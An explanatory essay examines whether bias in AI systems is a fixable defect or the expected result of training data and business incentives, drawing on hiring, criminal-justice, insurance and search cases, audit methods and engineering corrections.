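# Bias in AI systems: a defect, or the expected result of the data and the business behind them

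## What bias means and how a model comes to have it

Bias in an AI system is a systematic difference in how the system treats or describes groups of people. Employers use AI systems to sort job applications, universities to predict which students will struggle, and courts to estimate who will reoffend. Researchers have found differences by race or sex in many of these systems. Some people see the differences as the predictable result of the data the systems learn from and the business they serve, while others see them as a fault that engineers can find and repair. Critics of correction argue that uneven outputs can be accurate, or that correcting them is a political choice.

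Some of this disagreement is about words. "Bias", "defect" and "expected" each have several meanings, and a claim can be true under one meaning but false under another.

### The senses of "bias"

In statistics, bias is error that is consistently in one direction. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) traces the negative use of the word in that field to Ronald Fisher, who applied it to the gap between an estimate and the true value. A model that overestimates everyone's salary by $2,000 has a statistical bias, even though it makes the same error for every group.

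A learned association is a link a model makes between two things because they tend to occur together in its training data, the examples it learns from. A translation program trained mostly on text about male doctors may use the masculine form for a female doctor when translating into a language that marks gender. The association can match the data perfectly, and sometimes it also matches the world.

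Outcomes are unequal if, for example, 12% of male applicants get an interview and 8% of female applicants do. They are unjust if the difference also violates some moral standard, and showing that takes a further argument. Ghosh and Wilson give the example of a model that puts older adults and young children first in the queue for flu shots. The model discriminates by age, but few people would object, because flu is more dangerous for those groups.

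If a hiring model predicted exactly which applicants past recruiters would have picked, it would have no statistical error relative to those picks. But if the recruiters had avoided women, its results would still be unequal, and most people would call them unjust. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, account for such cases by defining bias as systematic deviation from a norm, which may be statistical, moral or social. Speakers therefore have to say which norm they mean, and often they don't. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, had already complained that some writers use the word as a description and others as a criticism.

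Researchers often leave bias undefined too. Ghosh and Wilson read 189 papers on bias in AI systems, published over ten years at four leading venues, and found that 155 of them (82%) gave no working definition of it. Their standard was strict. Of the 155 papers, 94 did supply a formula or a score, which Ghosh and Wilson consider too narrow to count, and the other 61 offered only examples. If a formula or score counted as a definition, the undefined share would be about a third. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025), a review of work on bias between cultures, put the undefined share at 25%. Four in five of the papers Ghosh and Wilson read studied gender, often because labelled data on gender were easy to get.

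Outside the literature on fairness, "bias" has still more meanings. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, used software to group 6,520 articles by the vocabulary of their abstracts. They ended up with 18 topics and placed only three of them under social and ethical bias. In research on neural networks, which are programs made of many small adjustable calculations, a "bias" is a number inside the model that engineers tune to improve accuracy. In medical imaging, it is a smooth distortion on a scan. Some computer scientists argue that a program with no prior leaning towards some patterns over others could not generalise from its examples. An engineer who says that bias is unavoidable may mean only that, without making any claim about how a system should treat women.

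### From past records to a rejected applicant

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, two early writers on ethics in computing, published the oldest widely used account of where bias comes from. They reserved the word for systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate", and divided such bias into three kinds by origin. Pre-existing bias is present in society or in the designers' attitudes before the system exists. Technical bias comes from the way the builders turn a human matter into something a computer can process. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or circumstances differ from those the designers had in mind.

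All of these can affect a single résumé screener. Suppose a firm receives 10,000 applications a year for analyst jobs and wants software to choose 500 people to interview. One applicant is a woman from a college where the firm has rarely recruited.

The firm starts with its records of past applicants. If its recruiters passed over women, or if few women applied, the records reflect that before anyone builds a model. The records are also incomplete, because the firm knows how the people it interviewed turned out but not how the people it turned away would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

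The firm must next choose a target, the quantity the model learns to predict. No database records who is a "good analyst", so the firm has to use something it did record, such as which applicants its recruiters picked, whom it eventually hired, or how managers rated them a year later. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for another quantity, and each reflects somebody's judgement. The choice of proxy matters a good deal. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) used a Fortune 500 firm's records and found almost no relation between a recruiter's inclination to interview an applicant and the firm's later decision to hire that person. A model that learned to imitate those recruiters would have copied their preferences for very little benefit. Li and colleagues instead trained their models to predict whether an interviewed applicant would receive and accept an offer.

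Proxies can also stand in for information the firm wants to leave out. The firm can delete the columns for sex and race, but a home postcode in the United States correlates with race, and a college or a sports club can reveal sex. Fazelpour and Danks conclude that withholding group membership from a model almost never removes the bias, because the remaining entries contain the same information.

The objective is the score that training, or the running system, tries to maximize. Li and colleagues compared two objectives on the same records. One model chose the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired. The other added credit for uncertainty, on the reasoning that a firm learns more from interviewing kinds of people it has rarely seen. As a simplified example, suppose interviewed applicants from two colleges had the same 20% success rate in the past, but one college had 2,000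 such applicants on file and the other had 40. The standard error is about 0.9 percentage points for the first college and 6.3 for the second. A model that uses the estimate alone scores applicants from the two colleges equally. A model that adds the standard error scores them 20.9% and 26.3%, so it ranks the applicant from the less familiar college higher.

Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people the firm's recruiters interviewed. The model that went by predicted chance alone would have cut that share to 4.2%, and the model that valued uncertainty would have raised it to 24.3%. Both models used the same records, so the difference came from the change of objective. Li and colleagues estimate that the firm would have hired 32% of the first model's picks and 27% of the second's, compared with 10% of the recruiters' picks. These results come from simulations on past applications,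 so nobody knows how either model would have done in daily use.

The firm then sets a cut-off, and how strict it is changes the size of the gap between groups, even when the model stays the same. Suppose the scores in two groups follow bell curves of equal width whose averages are half a standard deviation apart. A cut-off that admits half of the higher-scoring group admits about 31% of the other. A stricter cut-off that admits only 5% of the higher-scoring group admits 1.6% of the other, less than a third of the higher-scoring group's rate.

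The last stage is how people use the model. A recruiter may treat the score as one opinion among several, or may never open the file of anyone who scores below a cutoff. The firm may also use the screener for a different job or country, where the old patterns no longer hold. The woman from the unfamiliar college gets a low score and then a form rejection letter. Since nobody interviews her, the firm has no record of whether she would have done well, and it trains the next version of the model on data with the same gap.

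Amazon built a recruiting tool close to this. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. The team began in 2014, created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and had them recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés covered ten years and came mostly from men. By 2015 the company had noticed that the tool did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to neutralise the terms it had found, but the sources said the programs might still sort people in other discriminatory ways.

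The company had disbanded the team by early 2017. Besides sexism, Dastin's sources said, the tool had other problems. It often recommended unqualified people and returned results almost at random. Popular retellings usually give sexism as the only reason the team was disbanded. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

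### How auditors detect uneven outcomes

Economists developed the matched-pair test to study human employers. They send out fictitious applications, identical except for a name that suggests a Black or a White applicant, and count the replies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) describes an American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

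Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave the same test to 14 large language models, AI systems that learn from text to produce more of it. For each of 6,006 job advertisements, they wrote four pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name, one White and one Black. They told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview for each candidate. A pair shows a preference only if its two candidates get different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, said yes to only the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs and to only the candidate with the Black name in 443. The difference is 510 out of 24,024 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. Among the 13 models released in 2024 or later, none significantly favoured White names, and seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points.

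Those numbers come from one question asked in one way. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying the name, title, pronouns, memberships and a few descriptive words, and asked five models for several judgements on each. All five estimated roughly 1% to 3% higher pay for the male versions, while the lists of recommended jobs showed only a small gender difference. Part of the pay gap came from the descriptive words, since the male versions had terms like "decisive" where the female ones had "empathetic". When those words were identical, the male name, title and pronoun still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. In Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no test, by contrast, ten of the twelve newer models with results on gender favoured women. The two teams used different sets of models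 and different cues, so both findings can be right, but an auditor who ran only one of the tests would have got the wrong general impression.

Some studies report null results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes one by Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only the names in hiring, lending and medical cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after statistical correction, and asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them shifted the results about as much as the names did. A test that changes only the name can also miss bias that works through proxies. If both résumés in a pair mention a women's chess club, a penalty on that phrase lowers both scores equally, so the test doesn't detect it.

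Comparing error rates by group catches some of the bias that matched pairs miss, provided the auditor knows the true outcomes. If a screener rejects 20 of every 100 capable men and 40 of every 100 capable women, it wrongly rejects capable women at twice the rate of capable men, whatever the cause. When a system flags people as dangerous, auditors often look at the false positive rate, the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system flags. They may also check calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in every group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that an imperfect system generally cannot be calibrated and also have equal false positive rates when the groups differ in their base rates, meaning how common the outcome is in each group.

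The plainest evidence is a record of outcomes, showing who applied, who got an interview and who got the job. US courts compare such outcomes under the doctrine of disparate impact, by which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it burdens one group more without sufficient justification. However, a raw gap in the records does not identify its cause, and the records don't show how rejected applicants would have done. Li and colleagues addressed the missing outcomes in three ways. They looked at interviewed applicants alone, then estimated the prospects of the others from interviewed people with similar résumés. They also used the firm's random assignment of applications to screeners, some of whom were more lenient than others. Applicants who got through a strict screener did no better afterwards than those who got through a lenient one, which suggests that the recruiters were not spotting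 talent that the data left out.

### "Defect" and "expected"

A system can be defective because it departs from its design, from what its maker promised, or from a moral standard. A screener departs from its design if a programming error swaps two columns and it scores the wrong people. A tool sold as blind to sex departs from its maker's promise if it tracks sex. A system that violates a moral standard can be defective even when it does exactly what its designers specified and its seller advertised.

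"Expected" is just as loose. It can mean that an outcome was foreseeable (an informed person could have predicted it), inevitable (no available design would have avoided it), or intended. People easily move from the first claim to the others, but each needs quite different evidence.

Amazon's penalty on the word "women's" was a defect by most standards, but in one sense it was also expected. The software worked as designed in the narrow sense that it found patterns in old résumés. The penalty still defeated the purpose of the project if it ranked capable women below less capable men, and it violated a widely shared moral standard. *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US rights organisation, describes it as "virtually guaranteed" that a tool which looks for résumés like the old ones will reproduce the existing workforce.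 The ACLU wrote this with hindsight, after the Reuters report, but its reasoning relies only on facts that Amazon had in 2014.

The claim that bias is inevitable is harder to defend. When Li and colleagues changed the objective but used the same records, the results for Black and Hispanic applicants reversed, so the history in the data did not determine the outcome, at least at that firm. Nothing in Dastin's account suggests that anyone at Amazon intended the penalty, and the company's attempt to remove it suggests that it was unintended.

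## The view that bias is the expected result of data and business models

Many researchers think that cases like Amazon's are to be expected when a company trains software on the records of an unequal society and judges the software by what it earns or saves. Their view combines an argument about data with one about business. The two arguments are separable, since a court or a charity can train a tool on unequal records without seeking a profit. Few authors defend every step of both.

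### The argument from data

The argument from data has roughly these steps:

1. Records of human language and human decisions contain the inequalities of the society that produced them.
2. Training picks up whatever patterns help to predict the target, and it has no way of telling an unjust pattern from a harmless one.
3. Prediction carries those patterns forward, because it assumes that the future will resemble the past.
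4. If membership of a group helps to predict the target, a model that lacks the group label will rely on other data that carry the same information.
5. Therefore a system trained on such records will treat groups unequally unless someone intervenes.

The best-known evidence for the first two steps comes from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017). The paper examines word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (here, 300) computed from the words that appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Other researchers had already trained the embeddings on 840 billion words of web text.

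They modelled their test on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair, for example, flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. In place of reaction time they used cosine similarity, a number that is higher when two lists point in a more similar direction. For a word $w$ and two sets of attribute words $A$ and $B$, the association score is

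$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

Suppose "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.30 with male words and 0.20 with female words, while "nurse" has 0.15 and 0.35. Their scores are 0.10 and −0.20, so "engineer" leans male and "nurse" leans female. To compare two equal-sized sets of words $X$ and $Y$, such as technical and caring jobs, the test divides the difference between their average scores by the standard deviation of all the scores:

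$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

This effect size cannot exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only when all the words in $X$ have the same score and all the words in $Y$ share a different one. A permutation test regroups the words at random to measure how often chance gives a difference at least as large.

Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every human association they tried. Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. The same was true of names common among European Americans compared with names common among African Americans (1.41), and male names were more strongly associated than female names with career words, as opposed to family words (1.81). The researchers also scored the names of 50 occupations by how strongly they were associated with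 women, and the scores correlated at 0.90 with the actual percentage of women in those jobs in the United States in 2015. The same procedure therefore picked up a harmless preference, a racial prejudice and a labour statistic, and the scores alone can't be used to tell them apart.

The effect sizes deserve some caution. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias, and *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns that an effect may be an artefact of how the word lists are spread out. The result for occupations is harder to dismiss, because such an artefact would be unlikely to match employment figures.

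An early draft of the paper made the stronger claim that language "necessarily" contains human biases. In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a 2016 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Narayanan called the result inevitable and wrote that "bias is meaning", so removing bias from a model would damage its ability to understand language. Hal Daumé III objected in the comments that "male" is not part of the meaning of "doctor", even if the two words correlate. Bryson conceded that saying all bias is meaning might go too far, and the published title dropped "necessarily". Even the early claim was only about what a model learns. Narayanan proposed leaving the associations in place and controlling how the system acts on them, as people can learn not to act on their own.

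Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, gave the standard account of how software that learns from records of past decisions about people can disadvantage a group without anyone meaning it to. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) had already summarised the account for the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Two of the causes it identifies, a badly chosen target and examples that reflect past prejudice, appeared in the résumé screener described earlier. Another is a skewed sample. If a firm's records contain few older employees, and the good older ones have different backgrounds from the good younger ones, the model will mostly learn to recognise good younger employees.

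Bias can also arise because the data lack detail. Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's college, which may reveal little about skill, and some groups attend prestigious colleges less often. More detailed data would help employers find capable applicants from other colleges, but Barocas and Selbst suspected that many employers would not pay for such data when the college's name is free.

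The remaining source of bias that Barocas and Selbst describe is a proxy, a variable that accurately predicts what an employer wants to know but also correlates with race. Evolv, a company that predicted how long employees would stay, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of its best predictors. Because American cities are racially segregated, distance can also correlate with race, so Evolv left it out. Other companies used it. Barocas and Selbst call models of this kind "too good" because they accurately reflect how unevenly society distributes the qualities employers want. They found no obvious rule for how strong a correlation with race has to be before it becomes a concern. They also thought that data mining could reduce discrimination by giving managers less room to act on prejudice.

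Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) centres on the third step, about projecting the past forward. Mayson, a law professor, compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. She writes about tools that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit a crime. Most of these tools predict arrest instead, because nobody has a full record of who commits crimes. According to the FBI figures she cites, police made arrests for 45.6% of reported violent offences and 17.6% of reported property offences in 2017. By her calculation, police that year arrested Black people at at least twice the white rate in every category of crime except drink-driving and two other alcohol-related offences. For murder and robbery, the ratio was about seven to one.

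Such a gap could mean that police catch a larger share of Black offenders, or that the groups commit the crime at different rates. A model that predicts arrest accurately will give Black people higher scores in both cases. Suppose that 10% of the residents of two neighbourhoods commit an offence in a year, and that police catch 40% of the offenders in one and 20% in the other. The arrest rates are 4% and 2%, so an accurate model of arrest rates residents of the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although people in both neighbourhoods offend at the same rate.

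Mayson thinks the problem lies in prediction itself, since a judge who predicts what a defendant will do also relies on the past, only less precisely. She would therefore keep the tools where the data fairly represent serious crime, and have courts respond to high scores with support instead of detention where possible. Better records would not remove the problem if the inequality they describe is real. The computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich, whom Barlow (2023) interviewed in *Eye of the Beholder*, says that perfect data would still give "the perfect image of a distorted world".

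### Why a model finds proxies

Forbidding a model to use a trait may achieve little if the trait helps to predict the target. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, imagine a life insurer whose model sets prices to minimise claims. The model has no genetic information about customers, but it has data on their Facebook groups and detects that members of one group make more claims. The group campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The model sets higher prices for those members, and nobody at the insurer needs to know why membership predicts claims.

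Prince and Schwarcz call this proxy discrimination because the group is useful to the insurer only as a sign of its members' genes. Their statistical check is to add the genetic data to the model, after which group membership would probably stop predicting claims. The higher prices would also fall mostly on Black customers, so the practice would have a disparate impact by race. But the group would not be a proxy for race if factors such as income and access to health care explain any racial gap in life expectancy, because membership would then predict claims just as well in a model that already included race.

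Prince and Schwarcz write that such proxies are "virtually inevitable", but only when the forbidden trait contains predictive information that the model cannot get more directly from permitted data. Popular versions of the argument tend to omit this condition. The risk is greatest when the trait causes the outcome, as genes cause illness, and still substantial when the trait predicts the outcome for reasons that nobody can yet measure. It is lowest when the trait only stands in for something measurable, such as a college degree. A model that has data on degrees gains less from using the trait, so in those cases more data can reduce discrimination.

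In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng used the health records of more than 7.7 million patients to measure how much a model can infer about race from other data. Adding the medical information to names and locations revealed little more about the patients' race, and the estimates remained quite noisy. This counts against the idea that a model with enough data can identify everyone's race almost perfectly. It is weaker evidence against Prince and Schwarcz's argument, because a proxy can be useful to a model even if it is wrong about many individuals, and because many commercial models have names or addresses.

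### The argument from business

The argument from business starts with the people who choose the data and the target:

1. Companies build many widely used systems to earn or save money, and they keep the ones that do.
2. Money therefore guides what a system predicts, which data it learns from, whom it serves first and how thoroughly its makers test it.
3. The cheapest or most profitable choice often serves some groups worse, especially groups that are small, poor or missing from the records.
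4. The company loses little by this, because the people it harms often do not know about it and have little power as customers.
5. Therefore unequal treatment will persist until someone makes it expensive.

Noble (2018), in *Algorithms of Oppression*, applied this reasoning to web search. In 2011 she searched Google for "black girls" while looking for activities for her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins, and got a page of pornography. Two years later a United Nations campaign displayed Google's autocomplete suggestions for phrases about women, including that women should "stay at home" and "be slaves". The campaign treated the suggestions as a reflection of public beliefs. Noble objects that this blames users and overlooks the company that designs the ranking and sells the advertising. Her central claim is that Google "biases search to its own economic interests", and that racist and sexist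 material stays near the top partly because it is profitable.

Google's founders, Brin and Page, had a similar worry. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". But they meant consumers in general. To show that advertising leads to bias against Black women, Noble needs evidence that showing degrading results about them earned Google more than better results would have, and her examples do not provide it. She used a small number of searches from 2009 to 2015, chosen to illustrate the problem, and had no figures for what Google earned from them. She argues that popularity cannot explain the results, because users did not have to type "porn" to get it. But a ranking based on popularity could produce the same page if enough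 websites used the phrase and enough people clicked on them. By August 2012 Google had pushed pornography down the results for "black girls", although it still depended on advertising for its income.

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked in finance, extended the argument to scores for jobs, loans and insurance in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). She argued that companies treat revenue as proof that a scoring model works, whatever it does to the people it scores. In a passage that Noble quotes, O'Neil wrote that such models "tended to punish the poor and the oppressed in our society".

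The incentives are easiest to see in design choices. A company often builds a system to predict something it already records and cares about, such as cost. In one American health-care system, this meant predicting spending instead of illness. Companies also tend to use data that are cheap to collect. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that huge collections of text scraped from the web over-represent the people who write most online, such as young users in rich countries. They added that crude filters for obscene words can also remove writing by gay and transgender people, and that such collections are too large to document properly.

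Large markets attract companies partly because improving a product for a large group does more to lower its overall error rate. Suppose 95% of a product's users belong to one group and 5% to another. Cutting the small group's error rate by ten percentage points lowers the overall rate by half a point, while cutting the large group's rate by one point lowers it by 0.95. If the two improvements cost the same, a company that watches only the average will choose the second. Testing on small groups is also expensive. To measure an error rate of about 10% to within three points, a tester needs roughly 385 people from the group. If the group makes up 2% of users, a random sample would need more than 19,000 people to include that many. Recruiting members of the group directly costs less, but someone has to decide to pay for it.

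Secrecy makes it easier to avoid these costs. In the 2019 law review article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal argues that companies' property rights over their software prevent outsiders from examining it. She describes a complaint that employers had used Facebook's tools to show job advertisements only to men. The complainants' lawyer said it was hard to find women who could sue, because users "don't know" what they are not seeing.

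For this reason, some writers reject the word "glitch". The sociologist Ruha Benjamin, in *Race After Technology* (2019), treats an apparent glitch as evidence of how a system normally works. Meredith Broussard, a professor of data journalism, challenges the word in *More Than a Glitch* (2023). She uses "glitch" for a brief, isolated mistake and "bug" for something more serious, according to a net.wars review also titled *More Than a Glitch*. In an Otago Daily Times interview, *Bias between the zeroes and ones*, she said that mortgage algorithms were 40% to 80% more likely to turn down borrowers of colour because they had learned from a history of discriminatory lending. She said better data could not fix them "because there isn't better data". But a gap in refusals alone does not show that old data caused it, and a lack of better data would not rule out other repairs. In hiring simulations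 by Li and colleagues, for example, a new objective reversed the result with the same records.

### Which groups lose, and by how much

Parts of the argument lead to specific predictions. On Mayson's account, the group with more recorded arrests will get higher risk scores, by an amount that depends on the gap in arrest records. Caliskan and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained on web text will associate an occupation with women roughly in proportion to the share of its workers who are women. The general claim that an unequal society produces unequal systems is much weaker, because it doesn't specify the size of the effect and can be wrong about the direction.

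Past discrimination can even raise a group's scores. Suppose recruiters interview men with average résumés but only women with outstanding ones, and a model learns from how those applicants did. If 30% of the women and 20% of the men succeeded, and the model is given each applicant's sex but not everything the recruiters saw, it will tend to score women higher. This can happen when prejudice affects only who gets into the data. Prejudice lowers a group's scores when it affects the outcome the model learns to predict, as when managers underrate women's work.

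The newer language models that favoured Black names in Gao and colleagues' hiring test are also a problem for the expectation that models repeat the prejudices of their training text. Holders of the view can reply that companies deliberately trained these models not to discriminate, and that the argument applies only "unless someone intervenes". That reply is fair if they can show that the same models favoured White names before the extra training. Without that comparison, they could explain a bias in either direction after the fact.

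The business argument is even vaguer about who loses. Women are half the population and a huge market, so a theory that companies neglect small groups would not have predicted Amazon's bias against women, although the argument from data would have. The profit motive can also favour the group that usually loses, because a company that rejects capable applicants misses out on their talent. Nor could the firm choose between Li and colleagues' two models just by aiming for better hires, since both were expected to improve on its recruiters' choices.

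### Foreseeable and intended

Most people who hold this view do not accuse companies of wanting to discriminate, though some critics hear it that way. Barocas and Selbst describe the discrimination as an unintended product of how people use an algorithm. Katyal calls the errors that lead to it "innocent by nature". Prince and Schwarcz contrast a life insurer with the American banks that refused to serve Black neighbourhoods (redlining), in many cases precisely to avoid Black customers.

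Noble's language is less careful. Saying that Google biases search for profit suggests that the company does so on purpose. Evidence of that would have to come from inside Google, such as documents showing that managers knew of the harm and let it continue for the revenue. Her searches can show only that the results were degrading and that Google could have noticed.

The best reply from people who hold this view is that intention matters less than critics suppose. Prince and Schwarcz point out that some laws forbid the use of a trait even when it predicts accurately. Such laws exist mainly to prevent certain outcomes, such as a woman paying more for life insurance after reporting domestic abuse, and the outcome is as bad for her if nobody planned it. Barocas and Selbst add that designers choose what counts as a "good" employee, so they can and should consider the likely effect on different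 groups before they build anything. A company that could have foreseen a harm and did nothing may be negligent, and one that carried on after learning of the harm accepted it knowingly. Both are serious charges, but neither shows that the company wanted the harm. Evolv foresaw the problem with distance and avoided it.

### Evidence that would count against the view

The argument from data would be hard to defend if models trained on unequal records, with no correction, regularly treated groups equally, or if the gaps in their outputs were unrelated to the gaps in the records. Researchers could test this by training the same model on two sets of records that differ only in how unequal they are. To test for proxies, they could use Prince and Schwarcz's check, which adds the forbidden trait to the model's inputs. If the suspected proxies then predicted the target as well as before, they were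 not standing in for the trait.

Testing the business argument requires comparing organisations with different incentives. Mayson's examples fit it poorly, because courts do not earn money from risk scores, and a charitable foundation produced one of the tools she discusses. If commercial and non-commercial systems with similar data show similar gaps, profit is probably not the main cause. Supporters can answer that public bodies also want to save money and often buy their software from companies, but then they should be able to show that the gaps shrink when the pressure to cut costs does. Their argument would also be weaker if companies regularly found and repaired biases that were not losing them money, without prompting from journalists, regulators or courts.

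## The view that bias is a defect engineers can find and correct

Many economists and computer scientists accept that a model trained on unequal records will usually give unequal results, but they see this as a reason to repair the model. They think the fault has a specific source, such as a badly chosen target or too few examples from one group, and that an engineer who finds it can correct it. Some add that nobody can correct a biased recruiter or judge in this way. These claims are about what engineers could do, so they can be true even if companies seldom ask them to do it.

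### Why software may be easier to inspect than people

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) begins with the difficulty of proving discrimination in court. A manager who rejected a woman may lie about the reason or not know it himself. If someone showed him the same application again with only the applicant's sex changed, his answer might differ from the one he would have given the first time.

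Software that screens applicants can be separated into two programs. The trainer uses past records to produce the screener, which then scores new applicants. People choose which outcome the trainer should predict, which inputs it may consider and how it should learn, including which past cases it learns from. Once they have made those choices, the trainer produces the screener mechanically. On this view, if a gap between groups appears, an investigator can measure how much each choice contributed to it, and the remainder reflects differences between the groups that existed before anyone built the model.

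Suppose a program that screens applicants for sales jobs learned from managers' ratings and selects 12% of men and 8% of women. An investigator with the stored data can retrain it to predict actual sales. If the rates become 11% and 10%, most of the gap came from the ratings. Sales figures can also be biased, if customers prefer to buy from men. The investigator can run the same application twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's. She can also train the program on invented records in which women sell more than men, and become suspicious if it still prefers men. She can estimate how much revenue the firm would lose by narrowing the gap, which matters if the firm tells a court that the gap is a business necessity.

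In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) compared two of his studies. For a 2004 paper, he and Marianne Bertrand spent months faxing fictitious résumés to employers, and found that a white-sounding name raised callbacks by 50%. The result was an average, so it did not show which firms discriminated, and he knew of no training that reliably changed recruiters' behaviour. The other study examined software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. It underrated Black patients' needs because it predicted spending instead of illness. The researchers could examine the program's results for hundreds of thousands of patients. They built a prototype without the fault, and so did the manufacturer. When the researchers offered health systems free help with a replacement, many accepted.

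The comparison makes software look slightly better than it should, because the health researchers had patient records and scores that outsiders rarely get. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make firms keep their training data and let others examine it. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Their scheme also suits models that stay the same for a while. Companies constantly retrain search engines and advertising systems, and may not keep a copy of the version that was running on a given day.

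Defenders of algorithms also argue that human judgment is often worse. In data on New York City defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges jailed many low-risk people and released many high-risk ones. If the city had used a model to detain the riskiest defendants first, it could in principle have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten jail inmates, would have benefited most. These results come from a simulation, and nobody observed what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

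### How engineers correct a model

Deleting the columns for race and sex rarely fixes bias, so most corrections use data on group membership, though they need it at different stages. The World Economic Forum's *Why AI bias may be easier to fix than humanity's* proposes central databases of race, income, health and other sensitive details, which companies could use to test their models.

An engineer should also check that a gap is real before correcting it. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that audits of small groups often flag gaps that are only noise. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants regardless of group, and an auditor samples 20 applicants from each of two groups. The approval rates will differ by 20 percentage points or more in over a quarter of such audits, purely by chance.

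Rebalancing changes the training examples. If a firm has records of 900 men and 100 women, an engineer can collect more records of women, or count each woman's record nine times to give both groups equal weight. She needs to know the sex of the people in the training data, but not that of future applicants. But counting a record nine times adds no information, so the model may still fit the peculiarities of those 100 women. Rebalancing also doesn't help if the target is wrong, since repeating an unfair rating doesn't correct it.

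Constraining training changes the objective. Instead of minimising errors alone, the trainer minimises a combined score:

$$\text{error rate}+\lambda\times\text{gap between groups}$$

The gap may be a difference in approval rates (equal rates are called statistical parity) or in error rates. Suppose one model is wrong about 20% of people and has a 30-point gap in approval rates, while another is wrong about 22% and has a 10-point gap. If $\lambda$ is zero, training favours the more accurate model. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the totals (error rate plus $\lambda$ times the gap) are 0.26 and 0.24, so training favours the model with the smaller gap. Someone has to choose $\lambda$, and some critics regard that choice as political. The trainer needs to know the group of each person in the training data, but the finished model can run without it.

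Using a separate cut-off for each group changes the decision rule without changing the model. In the earlier example of two bell curves half a standard deviation apart, a cut-off that admitted half of one group admitted 31% of the other. Lowering the second group's cut-off by half a standard deviation would admit half of each group. This method is simple and precise, but the firm must know every applicant's group when it decides. It can also be illegal. Since 1991, US law has forbidden employers to use different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

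Kleinberg and colleagues would sometimes go further and give the model race or sex as an input. Suppose managers rate men honestly but give every woman the lowest mark. Because the ratings predict men's sales, a model trained without sex as an input will use them for everyone and score women lower. If sex is included, the model will learn to ignore the ratings for women.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested the idea on 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended four-year colleges. They simulated admissions with different models, holding the share of admitted students who went on to get low grades at 14%. With a model blind to race, 7% of the admitted students were Black. The share rose to 11% when they first equalised the two groups' average high-school results, and to 19% when the model used race. The sample of Black students was small, and the researchers concede that courts would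 be very uncomfortable with the practice.

Engineers usually correct language models by training them further. In preference training, people or written rules determine which of two answers is better, and training adjusts the model to make answers like the better one more likely. To reduce bias, engineers might include pairs in which one answer assumes that a nurse is a woman and the other does not. They do not need to know any user's race or sex, but they need many examples and a view of what equal treatment requires. Because the training changes many of the model's internal numbers at once, it is hard to predict how the model will answer questions unlike the examples.

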